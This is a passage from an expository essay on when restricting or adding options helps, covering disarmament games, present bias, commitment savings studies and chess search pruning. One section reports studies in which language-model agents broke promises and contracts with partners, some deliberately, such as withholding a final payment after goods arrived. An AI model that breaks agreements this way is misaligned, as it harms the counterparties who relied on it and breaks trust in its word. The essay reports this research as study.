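This doesn't help in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If one player gives up "defect", the other has no reason to follow, and the first player can foresee this. But it works in a version with a third option, "painful". The game looks the same to both players, so this table gives only a player's own payoff, with that player's choices in the rows:

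| Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other picks "painful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Painful** | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With every option available, both players defect and get 1. Suppose the first player gives up "defect". If the second player keeps it, he will defect, and her best response is "painful", which leaves each of them with 0.5. If he gives it up too, cooperating is the best remaining choice for both, and each gets 3. He will therefore give it up, so she can safely do so first.

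These players benefit from losing one option only because they still have another, "painful", that looks useless. "Painful" is worse than "defect" against every move the other player could make, and neither player ends up using it. But without it, the first player could not retaliate after disarming, and the second would have no reason to disarm.

Real disarmament usually removes a weapon, and therefore every plan that uses it. Deng and Conitzer (2018), in *Disarmament Games with Resources*, modelled this with two players who each have weapons x and y. Using either weapon lowers the other player's payoff by 2, and using x also raises the user's own payoff by 1. In the best equilibrium without disarmament, both players use only x and get −1 each.

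They can each reach 0 in three steps. The first player destroys x, the second destroys both weapons, and the first then destroys y. Keeping y until the end lets the first player punish the second for refusing to disarm, which would leave the second with at most 1 − 2 = −1. The threat is believable because using y doesn't lower its owner's payoff. A weapon that also hurt its owner would not work as well, since a player who thinks only of the remaining payoffs would never use it.

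Players can also disarm gradually. In a prisoner's dilemma without the "painful" option, but with the same payoffs for cooperating and defecting as above, the players could take turns lowering a limit on how likely they are to defect. If they knew which step was the last, the player due to take it would refuse, so the other player would refuse the step before it, and so on back to the first. Deng and Conitzer avoid this by having a random draw after each step decide whether disarmament ends there. Lowering one's own limit by one percentage point reduces one's payoff by 0.01, and the same cut by the other player raises it by 0.03. A step can therefore be worthwhile as long as there is at least a one-in-three chance that the process continues. When the chance of stopping at each step is very small, both players' payoffs come close to 3. But each player would have to verify a limit on the other's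 probability of defecting, which is harder than counting missiles.

When players can only remove whole options, deciding whether they can reach a given outcome is NP-complete, even if they have just three turns, so no known method is fast in every case. A more practical difficulty is that there is always an equilibrium in which nobody disarms. Deng and Conitzer think players would probably choose a better one if they could find it, but their proofs don't guarantee that.

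### Improvements that hold however the game is played

Showing that disarmament helps usually requires predicting how the players will behave afterwards. Showing that it is a safe Pareto improvement requires less prediction. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however they would have played, and can leave at least one better off. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) asked when disarmament achieves this. They define disarmament as a commitment not to take certain actions, which one player can make alone or several can make on condition that the others do too. Anyone watching the game can see whether a player has broken the commitment, so a court or the threat of a bad reputation could enforce it.

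Removing "defect" from both players in the prisoner's dilemma is a simple example, since both would otherwise defect. A more interesting case is one where nobody can predict the outcome. Suppose the drivers in a game of chicken each choose between a fast car and a slow car, as well as between swerving and driving on. If only one picks the fast car, that driver gets 2 and the other gets −11, whatever else they do. If their cars match, the payoffs are:

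| Outcome | Both in fast cars | Both in slow cars |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0 each | 0.5 each |
| One swerves | −1 for that driver, 1 for the other | 0 for that driver, 1 for the other |
| Crash | −10 each | −4.5 each |

The fast car is better whatever the other driver does, so by default both race in fast cars. If they both give up their fast cars, every payoff moves halfway towards 1. This doesn't change how the outcomes compare, so each driver has the same reasons to swerve or drive on as before. Whichever outcome they reach, neither driver gets less than they would have in the fast cars, and at least one gets more.

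The drivers may find it harder to agree that both will swerve than to agree that both will use slow cars. A driver who expects the other to give way expects to get 1, so she would turn down an agreement to swerve, which is worth 0 to her, but she loses nothing by agreeing to use slow cars. Again, neither driver can do this alone, because a driver in a slow car gets −11 against a fast one.

The argument relies on two assumptions about the players. First, removing an option that is always worse than another doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Drivers who become bolder because a slow crash looks less frightening would violate the second assumption, and might crash when they would otherwise have swerved. Sauerberg and Oesterheld don't assume that the players reach a Nash equilibrium.

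Checking whether a particular disarmament is a safe Pareto improvement is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. This is true even with two players when only one of them gives up a single action. Deciding whether a game has any such disarmament is NP-complete, even if only one specified player may disarm. The difficulty comes from comparing large games under every possible relabelling. The check is quick if, as in the prisoner's dilemma, every outcome that could occur after disarmament is at least as good for everyone as every outcome that could occur before it.

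### How often removing an option helps

All these games were chosen or built to show that losing an option can help. *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?*, a simulation study on the forum LessWrong, instead generated payoff tables at random. For each table, it found all the Nash equilibria and averaged each player's payoff across them. It then deleted one of the row player's options and repeated the calculation. A player counted as better off if the new average was higher.

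Removing one of the row player's options usually helped her in less than a third of games, and it helped the column player in about half. It helped her most often when both players had many options, such as six each, and seldom when she had many and he had few. The column player's result is as expected, because the two players' payoffs are unrelated in these games and a change in what she does is about as likely to help him as to hurt him.

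In Chicken, the method averages the row driver's three equilibrium payoffs of 1, −1 and −0.1 to get about −0.03. Deleting her "swerve" option raises that average to 1, and deleting "drive on" lowers it to −1. So even in the standard example of a helpful restriction, deleting one of her options at random hurts her half the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, deleting one player's "defect" option hurts that player, and deleting "cooperate" changes nothing.

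The study started with three options per player, so it left out both of those games. When a reader pointed this out, the study's author agreed to rerun it. Another reader objected that the results must depend heavily on which games people actually face. This objection is more serious, because real payoffs are not independent random numbers. Drivers on the same road all suffer from the same congestion, and both sides lose from a war. The simulation also counted how often a deletion helped without measuring by how much, and it treated all equilibria as equally likely. Still, it suggests that removing a player's options without understanding the game usually won't help that player.

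### Adding options instead

Players can also escape a prisoner's dilemma by gaining an option. Suppose they can sign an enforceable contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and any payment above 1 would have the same effect.

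A mediator can achieve this without payments. Each player can let the mediator choose for them. The mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than choosing for oneself, and it is better if the other player also delegates. A navigation service could do something similar for drivers by sending a few of them along the link road each day.

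In *Changing the Game* (2026), Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman argue that adding an option often isn't enough. In one of their examples, two players use an old technology and get 3 each. They would get 5 each if both switched to a new one, but a player who switches alone gets 1, so staying with the old technology remains an equilibrium even when the new one is available. Removing the old technology ends that equilibrium. In this game, removing it from just one player is enough, because the other then does better by switching too.

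Their argument assumes that players stay in their existing equilibrium for as long as it remains one, which they call status-quo inertia. That is plausible for an industry with factories and suppliers built around an old standard, but their examples illustrate the assumption without testing it. The assumption would also count against voluntary disarmament, where doing nothing always remains an equilibrium, and only a restriction imposed from outside avoids that problem.

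In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of added options on language models. They used the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs at the start of this section and three other games in which self-interest leads to a poor result for everyone. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran almost every possible combination of models three times.

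They compared four changes to the games. In one, the models met the same partner repeatedly. In another, they met new partners whose past behaviour they could see. In the other two, each model proposed a mediator or a contract, all the models voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to use the winner. The table shows the models' payoffs on a scale from 0% (the payoff when everyone defects) to 100% (the payoff when everyone cooperates). The last column gives the result after a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

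| Change to the game | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with their full background | 23% | not tested |
| New partners, with only their own record | 32% | not tested |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

All of these versions still have an equilibrium in which everyone defects. The models mostly left it anyway when they had contracts or mediators, which is evidence against the idea that added options do little. This isn't a direct test of status-quo inertia, though, because the models had no long-established way of playing together.

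Contracts helped some models more than others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 56%. This is possible because a contract can transfer points between players as well as encourage cooperation. A company's negotiating agent might therefore accept poor terms even when the group does well. GPT-4o averaged 45% with contracts and 24% with mediators, partly because it did not consistently delegate to the mediator that won the vote.

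### Contracts that language models negotiate and break

CoopEval applied the agreed payments automatically. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared promises that nobody enforces with contracts that a program enforces. Two copies of the same model cross a small board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player can promise to pay for some of the other's later moves but then break the promise.

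Across six models, players failed to keep 32% of these promises, including cases where a player had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. In the most successful type of contract, the players agreed in advance which squares each would pay for, and the program transferred the chips automatically. A player who could not pay scored zero. These contracts raised the pair's combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

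On boards where only one player needed help, the weaker player's average score was 68% higher with this type of contract, and the stronger player's did not change significantly. The stronger player could have demanded something in return for helping, but the models often agreed to cover an equal number of squares for each other.

The form of the contract also mattered. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% of the time with the automatic version. With an informal contract, where a judge model interpreted the players' negotiation at each move, the figure was 46%. The two kinds of contract covered about as many squares, and players usually still needed some further trades under either one. But they made fewer of those trades with the informal contract, often citing it as their reason for declining. Adding an option therefore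 left these players worse off than having no contract. Most models played each board only once, always against a copy of themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how different models would deal with one another.

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, studied longer agreements that nobody enforced. A customer and a supplier carried out a contract for regular deliveries over 11 weeks of alternating payment and production. The researchers wrote 180 contracts themselves to separate keeping a contract from negotiating one. They paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol with a programmed partner that kept to the contract as long as the model did.

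The models broke the contract without provocation in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which typically withheld the final payment once all the goods had arrived. This earned it an average of 366, compared with 344 for a programmed customer that honored the contract. The customer's side gains at the supplier's expense, so a principal who looks only at profit would judge the agent more capable.

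The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to fulfil as when they were hard, so difficulty alone does not explain the breaches. In a preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning, 93.6% of customers' breaches looked deliberate, compared with 55.6% of suppliers'. Telling the models not to be the first to break the contract, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but it also lowered their earnings, particularly as suppliers.

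An instruction of this kind still lets the customer withhold payment. An escrow service, which holds the customer's money and releases it on delivery, would remove that option. Unlike paying in advance, it would also protect the customer from a supplier that takes the money and delivers nothing. A customer that intends to pay gives up little by using escrow, and it gains if suppliers would otherwise charge more or refuse the order because they have learned to expect a missing final payment.

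## Temptation: preferring a menu without the tempting item

The customer who withholds the final payment breaks an agreement with somebody else. People also break plans that concern only themselves, and a restriction can help them too, even though nobody else reacts to it. These cases violate the assumption that an agent chooses by the same preferences we use to judge the result.

### A planner who will change her mind

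Suppose a chore takes 6 units of effort and brings a benefit of 10 the next day. The person deciding whether to do it counts whatever happens today in full and everything later at half its value, a pattern economists call present bias. On Monday, doing the chore on Tuesday looks worth ½ × (−6 + 10) = 2, so she plans to do it. On Tuesday the effort is immediate, so the chore looks worth −6 + ½ × 10 = −1, and she skips it, although she has learned nothing new. On Monday she would therefore give up the option of skipping, even though she would want it back on Tuesday.

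Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that if the weight on a future event depends on how far away it is, a person can be sure of keeping to her plans only if she discounts at a constant rate. Someone who takes off 10% for each day of delay values Tuesday's chore at 0.9 × (−6) + 0.81 × 10 = 2.7 on Monday and at 3 on Tuesday. Each passing day multiplies every value by the same factor, so a good plan can't become a bad one.

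Anyone who discounts differently and doesn't notice keeps making plans and dropping them. Strotz called such people spendthrifts. Someone who notices can precommit by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz took his academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest he could have used. The other strategy, which he called consistent planning, is to choose the best plan that the person will actually follow. In the example, consistent planning doesn't get the chore done, but it may stop her from buying supplies for it on Monday.

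### Deadlines and other deleted paths

In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) represent such problems as graphs. Each node is a stage of progress towards a goal, and each edge is a step with a cost. At every node, the agent chooses the path that appears to have the lowest total cost, counting the next step in full and discounting all later ones. It takes one step and then recalculates. The agent is naive, meaning it expects to follow the path it has just chosen.

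In one of their examples, a student has three weeks to complete two projects. A week costs her 1 if she only attends class, 4 if she also does one project, and 9 if she does both. Finishing the course is worth 16, but she counts later costs and the reward at half, so the reward always looks like 8. Write (2, 0) for the node where two weeks have passed and she has done no projects. At the start, her cheapest-looking plan is to do nothing in week 1 and then one project in each remaining week, which looks like 1 + ½ × (4 + 4) = 5. After a week she is at (1, 0) and calculates again:

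| Plan from (1, 0) | Next node | How costly it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then do both projects | (2, 0) | 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5 |
| One project now, one in week 3 | (2, 1) | 4 + ½ × 4 = 6 |
| Both projects now | (2, 2) | 9 + ½ × 1 = 9.5 |

She waits. At (2, 0), doing both projects would take 9 units of effort immediately for a reward that seems worth 8 to her, so she drops the course after putting in 2 units of effort for no reward.

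The instructor can prevent this by requiring the first project by the end of week 2, which deletes the node (2, 0). At (1, 0), the student's best remaining plan seems to her to take 6 units of effort, which is less than 8, so she does a project. The other project takes 4 units a week later, and she finishes. Her total effort is 9, for a reward of 16.

A student who practised Strotz's consistent planning would not need the deadline. At (1, 0) she would foresee that waiting leads to dropping out, so she would do one project straight away. The deadline therefore helps only a student who misjudges what she will do later. That student sees no reason to ask for a deadline, but she has no reason to object to one at the start either, because her initial plan already meets it.

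Procrastination can do far more harm than dropping a course. Suppose a job takes 1 unit of effort today and half as much again with each day of delay, while waiting takes no effort. Tomorrow's 1.5 units look like 0.75 to the agent, so it waits, and the next day it reasons the same way. If it must finish by day ten, it spends about 58 units. Kleinberg and Oren proved that wherever the wasted effort grows exponentially with the size of the graph, the graph contains a large copy of this structure, in which the agent can repeatedly either finish the job or put it off. Someone deleting options to help the agent should therefore look first at the chances to postpone.

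Deleting a path can also do harm, even if the agent would never have followed it to the end. Suppose learning the violin is worth 16 to a beginner who again counts everything later at half, so the reward counts as 8 until she finishes. Starting takes 3 units of effort. After that she can take an intensive course, which takes 8 units and then 1, or a relaxed one, which takes 4 and then 7. At the outset she prefers the intensive course, whose total effort counts as 3 + ½ × 9 = 7.5. That is below 8, so she starts. Once she has started, the intensive course counts as 8 + ½ × 1 = 8.5, which is too much, but the relaxed one counts as 4 + ½ × 7 = 7.5, so she takes it and finishes. Without the intensive course she would never start, because at the outset the relaxed one counts as 3 + ½ × 11 = 8.5.

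With only the relaxed course available, the whole undertaking would look like 8.5 at the outset and she would never begin. With only the intensive course, she would begin and then give up. With both available, she finishes, but only because she wrongly believes she will take the intensive course. Kleinberg and Oren, who describe a violinist of this kind, point out that a designer who relies on such beliefs may be deceiving the agent, though the result can also be good for her.

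Dividing a task differently can help without removing any options. Suppose a task takes 12 units of effort and brings a reward worth 16, and the weights people put on the future are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the task is a single step, only the quarter of people with a weight of at least 0.75 will do it. If the designer splits it into a step that takes 4 units followed by one that takes 8, everyone with a weight of at least 0.5 completes both. Twice as many people finish, and nobody quits after the first step.

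### When the uneaten burger has a cost

In Strotz's theory, a tempting option does harm only if the person will take it. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, allow it to do harm even when she resists. They consider someone who chooses a menu in the morning, perhaps by choosing a restaurant, and picks a meal from it at lunchtime. Their theory starts from her ranking of menus. Three of its axioms adapt standard assumptions about choice under risk: she can rank all menus consistently, tiny changes to a menu don't cause jumps in its value, and mixing two menus with the same chance of a third doesn't reverse their order. The fourth axiom, set betweenness, is new. In symbols, where ≽ means "is at least as good as" and A ∪ B is the menu that combines A and B,

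$$A \succcurlyeq B \quad\text{implies}\quad A \succcurlyeq A \cup B \succcurlyeq B.$$

Suppose a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B. If she has no temptations, she judges a menu by its best item, so the menu that combines A and B is exactly as good to her as A. Set betweenness also allows the combined menu to be worse than A, but never worse than B. The axiom follows if options she doesn't choose can never help her and only the most tempting option can hurt her. It rules out preferring the combined menu to both A and B, as a person in Kreps's theory may do because she doesn't yet know her tastes.

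Gul and Pesendorfer proved that a ranking satisfies the four axioms exactly when two functions, u and v, give each menu the value

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y).$$

Here u(x) is the value of x when it is the only item on the menu, and v(x) measures how tempting it is. At lunchtime she picks the item with the highest u + v, a compromise between the two. The cost of self-control is v for the most tempting item minus v for the one she picks.

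Let a salad have u = 10 and v = 0, and let a burger have u = 4. The table shows what each menu is worth if the burger is mildly tempting and if it is very tempting:

| Menu | v(burger) = 3 | v(burger) = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 | 10 |
| Burger only | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 10 − 3 = 7 | 12 − 8 = 4 |

With v(burger) = 3, the salad has the higher u + v, at 10 against 7. She eats the salad, but the cost of self-control is 3, so the menu is worth 7. With v(burger) = 8, the burger has the higher u + v, at 12 against 10. She eats it and has no cost of self-control, but the menu is worth only as much as a burger. Her choice switches at v(burger) = 6. Below 6, each extra unit of temptation lowers the menu's value by 1. Above 6, more temptation doesn't change the menu's value, because she no longer resists.

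The uneaten burger lowers the value of the menu because she has to resist a craving throughout lunch. As with Velleman's dinner invitation, one could preserve monotonicity by treating "salad with a burger in reach" and "salad" as different outcomes. Gul and Pesendorfer extend their theory to preferences over pairs consisting of a menu and the item chosen from it.

Strotz's diner changes her preferences between morning and noon, so in a vegetarian restaurant she would be annoyed at lunchtime that she can't have a burger. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences all day. When v(burger) = 8, she eats the burger, but even then she ranks that lunch (4) below a salad in a restaurant that serves no burgers (10). If v becomes very large compared with u, resisting becomes too hard and she always takes the most tempting item, as Strotz's diner does.

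Set betweenness rules out some plausible cases. Temptations might add up, so that a burger and a cake together are harder to resist than either alone, but only the more tempting one counts in the formula. Someone might also prefer a menu with only a burger to one with a burger and a salad, because she would feel guilty about eating the burger only if she could have had the salad. Gul and Pesendorfer excluded such cases so that any departure from the standard theory would come from temptation alone.

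### Testing for the cost of resisting

A diner who values the menu of both at 7, between 10 and 4, may not be accounting for the effort of self-control. She might instead expect to give in half the time, which averages ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. Her ranking of the menus is the same under both explanations, so telling them apart requires knowing what she expects to choose and what she actually chooses when she faces the temptation she wanted to avoid.

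In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) ran a laboratory experiment with 120 participants at New York University. They had to watch a changing number on a screen for 45 minutes and enter it at five prompts, each worth $2. The temptation was to read a strange personal story written by somebody in the room, which meant losing the pay for one prompt. Participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access, and the freedom to decide during the task. A lottery then assigned the menus, favouring higher-ranked ones but often giving people the free choice regardless of their ranking. This let Toussaert observe people facing a temptation they had asked to avoid.

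The largest group, 36% of participants, ranked no access first, the free choice second and certain access last. Some of them may have been nearly indifferent, because they didn't have to give up anything for their ranking. When Toussaert counted only preferences that people would give up a little money or time for, the share fell to 23%. Only 2.5% ranked the menus as Strotz's theory predicts for someone who expects to give in, with the free choice no better than certain access.

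Participants also guessed, for a reward, what another person with the same ranking would do. Of the 43 people in the largest group, one guessed that the other person would read the story. Of the 27 in this group who were given the free choice, one read it, compared with a quarter of the other participants. These people expected to resist and did, so giving in occasionally can't explain why they wanted the story removed.

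It is harder to show that resisting was a burden for them. Among all participants, 52% of those without access answered every prompt correctly, against 32% of those with the free choice. After Toussaert adjusted for the menus that people had preferred, a gap of about 19 percentage points remained, but it was only marginally significant and the experiment was too small to measure it well. If resisting is often a burden, counting relapses understates the benefit of removing temptations. Toussaert's example is a smoking ban, which could make abstaining easier for former smokers who would have stayed off cigarettes anyway.

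About a third of the participants ranked the free choice first, violating set betweenness. Their number roughly halved when participants had to pay for their preferences. Still, the result is a reason not to remove an option from everyone because some people would rather not have it.

### Savings accounts that people cannot open

Outside the laboratory, much of the evidence comes from savings. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank in the Philippines that offered a new account to 710 randomly chosen clients. Clients who opened one set a date or an amount as a goal and could not withdraw money until they reached it. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so its only added attractions were the restriction and any motivation that comes from naming a goal.

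Of the 710 clients, 202 (28%) opened the account. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to do so. After twelve months, average savings in the group assigned to receive the offer, including clients who turned it down, had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group. That gain equaled 81% of what clients had held before.

Clients' results varied widely around the average. Half of those who opened an account never made another deposit. Of the 62 who chose a goal amount, only six reached it within a year. These figures appear in John (2018), *When Commitment Fails*, which tested a stronger product with another Philippine bank. John offered half of 913 people an account with fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits, and each client chose a penalty, payable to charity, for falling behind. John offered another quarter the earlier kind of account, which only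 blocked withdrawals, and offered the rest neither.

The account with fixed deposits attracted 27% of those offered it and raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, compared with 148 for the account that blocked withdrawals. But 55% of the clients who opened it defaulted and paid between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults happened immediately after opening, so most defaulters lost money without having saved. Clients could also lose money in the account that blocked withdrawals. If they had set a goal amount and stopped depositing, they could not get their first deposit back, and the bank's fees for inactive accounts would eventually use it up.

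John's explanation is that many clients partly understood their own weakness and chose penalties too small to overcome it. In the chore example, doing the chore looks worth −1 on Tuesday, so only a penalty above 1 will get it done. Suppose that on Monday she underestimates her bias, expects the chore to look worth −0.5, and signs up for a penalty of 0.75, thinking it is enough. On Tuesday she prefers losing 0.75 to losing 1, so she skips the chore and pays. She is worse off than she would have been without the contract, whereas with a penalty of 1.5 she would have done the chore and paid nothing.

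The timing of the defaults doesn't fit well with bad luck, another possible cause. Most clients either stopped right after the first deposit or completed the whole plan, whereas illness and lost income would have interrupted plans at all stages. John also found that people who seemed more aware of their present bias were less likely to open the account, and that those who did open it chose higher penalties and defaulted less. These are correlations based on survey measures, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

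John also compared how often people took up commitments in earlier studies, and how often they then did what they had committed to:

| Commitment | Took it up | Followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed savings deposits with a penalty | 27% | 45% |
| Savings lost unless the person passes a nicotine test | 11% | 34% |
| Stake lost after 14 days without a gym visit | 12% | 63% |
| Prepaid doctor's visits for high blood pressure | 14% | 34% |
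| Future tax refund promised to a locked account | 37% | 43% |

A smoker who fails the test may still have cut down, so people who don't follow through aren't necessarily worse off. The smoking contract raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points among everyone offered it, but most of the people who sign a contract can lose from it even when the average effect is a gain. A review by J-PAL (2021), a research centre that runs randomised trials on poverty, covered twelve evaluations of 21 commitment savings products and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

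### Why so few people ask for restrictions

Most people are not eager to pay for restrictions, which is surprising if temptation is so common. Toussaert cites an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues in which 59% of participants wanted a commitment when it was free, but almost nobody wanted one for 25 cents. In Toussaert's own experiment, participants in the largest group would pay an average of 14 cents to lose access to the story.

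Part of the reason is that the people who most need a restriction may not know they need one. The student in Kleinberg and Oren's example expects to do her first project in week 2, so she sees no point in a deadline. A person who knows herself well may see that the contract is too weak and decline it. That leaves people who realize they need a commitment but don't know themselves well enough to choose the right penalty. Demand for commitment is therefore a poor measure of how many people would benefit from it.

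Demand for commitment can also overstate how much people want it. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) found that many people took up contracts to visit the gym more often, and that the contracts increased exercise. But in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, Suchy and Toussaert (2024) note recent evidence that some demand for commitment may come from mistakes. They planned a study on a food-ordering platform that asks people for their preferences twice, by several methods, to see whether their answers stay the same.

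A milder commitment may also be enough. In *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*, Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2025) randomly offered people appointments for HIV tests and commitment devices with real stakes. They found that an ordinary appointment could replace the stronger device and got more people tested, particularly those with self-control problems. An appointment removes no options, since people can still miss it.

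### Keeping a way out

Strotz asked why people don't bind themselves more often. His answer was that they are uncertain about what they will want and what chances they will have, so they also pay to keep options open. Suppose the chore usually costs 6 but would cost 20 in an emergency. Counting costs and benefits in full, doing it is worth 4 on a normal day and −10 in an emergency. Without commitment she never does it and gets 0. If she makes skipping impossible, she gains on average only if the chance of an emergency is below 2 in 7, or about 29%.

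A penalty of 2 works better. On a normal day she does the chore, because skipping it would save her 1 but incur the penalty of 2. In an emergency she skips it and takes the penalty. The penalty is worth having as long as the chance of an emergency is below two in three. A smaller penalty would be better, provided it stays above 1, because she would lose less in emergencies. But the closer it is to 1, the more likely a small misjudgement of her bias will lead her to skip the chore and incur the penalty as well. Someone unsure of her willpower should choose a higher penalty than the one she calculates to be best.

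Exceptions are another way to keep some flexibility. Ashraf and colleagues let clients withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away, if they had documents to prove it. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. Clients with a goal amount could also have used an unintended loophole, by borrowing the missing sum for five minutes and emptying the account, but Ashraf and colleagues saw no sign that anyone did. The client herself may look for such a loophole, whereas in Schelling's house sale it was the seller who had a reason to get round the buyer's bet.

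### Whose preferences should count

A person may welcome a restriction when planning on Monday and resent it on Tuesday, and it isn't obvious that Monday's view should win. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" and compared them to brothers who share an estate. Each year the oldest brother decides how to divide the income, then dies, and the next oldest takes over. If the oldest ties up the money in a trust, he protects his own favourites against the next brother's. An outsider can't call that an improvement without siding with one brother over another.

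Gul and Pesendorfer avoid the conflict by assuming that the diner has only one set of preferences, so removing the burger makes her better off by her own standards at every hour. If that assumption is wrong and her preferences change at noon, the vegetarian restaurant helps the morning diner at the expense of the hungry one. Toussaert's results suggest that some people fit Gul and Pesendorfer's description, at least with a mild temptation that most of them resisted. They provide less evidence about people who give in, whom deadlines and locked accounts most often restrain.

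Strotz suggested letting people bind themselves if the restriction starts a couple of years ahead. A person is probably as good a judge as anybody of how to divide resources between two distant years, because neither is close enough to distort her view. Kleinberg and Oren apply much the same standard when they measure the student's result by her undiscounted costs. Strotz's rule doesn't support a person who accepts a binding debt to spend the money today, because she chooses to restrict her later options while the temptation is in front of her.

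## Game search and learning: discarding moves to save computation

A chess player can play better by considering fewer moves, because she then has more time to think about each one. She has no temptation to resist, and her opponent cannot see which moves she is considering, but the assumption that comparing options uses no resources does not hold for her.

The chess program Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human player, normally works out only the best move, but a user can ask for the second-best move as well, or for the best five. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, with the same thinking time, working out two moves instead of one lowers the program's Elo rating by 97 points, and working out five lowers it by 235. These gaps predict scores of about 36% and 21% against the ordinary version, where 50% would be an even match. The same page lists a gain in rating when both versions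 look equally far ahead, however long that takes, so the loss comes from having less time for the best move. Stockfish's developers therefore advise players to ask for only one move.

The number of positions a program must consider multiplies with each move it looks ahead. A typical chess position has about 35 possible moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, leads to 35⁴ = 1,500,625 final positions. A program that considered only six moves in each position could look eight moves ahead with about the same amount of computation, since 6⁸ = 1,679,616.

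Pruning means discarding options during a search without examining them fully. The discarded moves remain legal, so the player has the same options but fully examines fewer of them. Pruning can help a player with limited time if she would otherwise have spent that time examining a bad move, but a perfect chess player could not gain from it, or from having a legal move removed altogether.

### Skipping moves that cannot matter

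Some pruning is certain to leave the result unchanged. Suppose a program must choose between moves A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. Every final position has a score, and higher scores are better for the program. The opponent will pick the reply with the lowest score, so a move is worth the lowest number in its row:

| Move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worth |
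|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| **B** | 2 | skipped | skipped | at most 2 |
| **C** | 1 | skipped | skipped | at most 1 |

The program examines all of A's replies and finds that A is worth 3. It then looks at the first reply to B, which scores 2. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth 2 at most. A is already better, so the program can skip B's other replies. The same happens with C. The program has examined five of the nine positions, and no score in the other four could have changed its choice. This method is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the least the program can already be sure of getting, and beta is the most its opponent will have to allow.

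The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. Suppose the skipped positions all score 4, and the program examines C first, then B, then A. Each move is better than the one before, so the program can never stop early. It examines all nine positions and still chooses A.

For a tree with b moves in every position and a depth of d moves, Moore and Knuth (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, worked out how many final positions the method examines if it always tries the best move first:

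$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1 \quad\text{instead of}\quad b^d,$$

where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. To see why, consider what the program has to establish in the small tree. To show that it can get at least 3, it needs only one good move of its own, but it must check every reply to that move. To show that it can't get more than 3, it must check every move of its own, but needs only one good reply to each. In a deeper tree the same holds at every turn, and about half the turns belong to each side. The two checks have one final position in common, which is why the formula subtracts 1. The small tree gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For chess, with b = 35 and d = 4, the number falls from 1,500,625 to 2,449.

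The Chessprogramming wiki gives figures for 40 moves per position. Without pruning, looking eight moves ahead means evaluating 6.55 trillion final positions. With pruning, it takes 5,119,999 if the program always tries the best move first, about twice as many as an unpruned search needs to look four moves ahead. A real program can't always do this, because finding the best move is the purpose of the search. It has to guess a good order, and a wrong guess makes the search slower but doesn't make its answer worse.

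### Skipping moves that are probably bad

Forward pruning discards moves that look unpromising without first showing that they can't matter. According to *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008), most chess programs until the mid-1970s picked a few plausible moves in each position and ignored the rest. They missed too many tactical shots, and often lost to other programs once those could examine every move to a depth of five or more. Forward pruning returned in a better form in the early 1990s, and programs that used it had won every world computer championship from 1992 until the paper was written.

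In the better form, null-move pruning, the program simulates passing its turn, which the rules of chess forbid, and uses a quick, shallower search to estimate how good its position would be. If the position is still so good that the opponent would have avoided it by playing differently earlier, the program skips the full search, because a real move should do even better than a pass.

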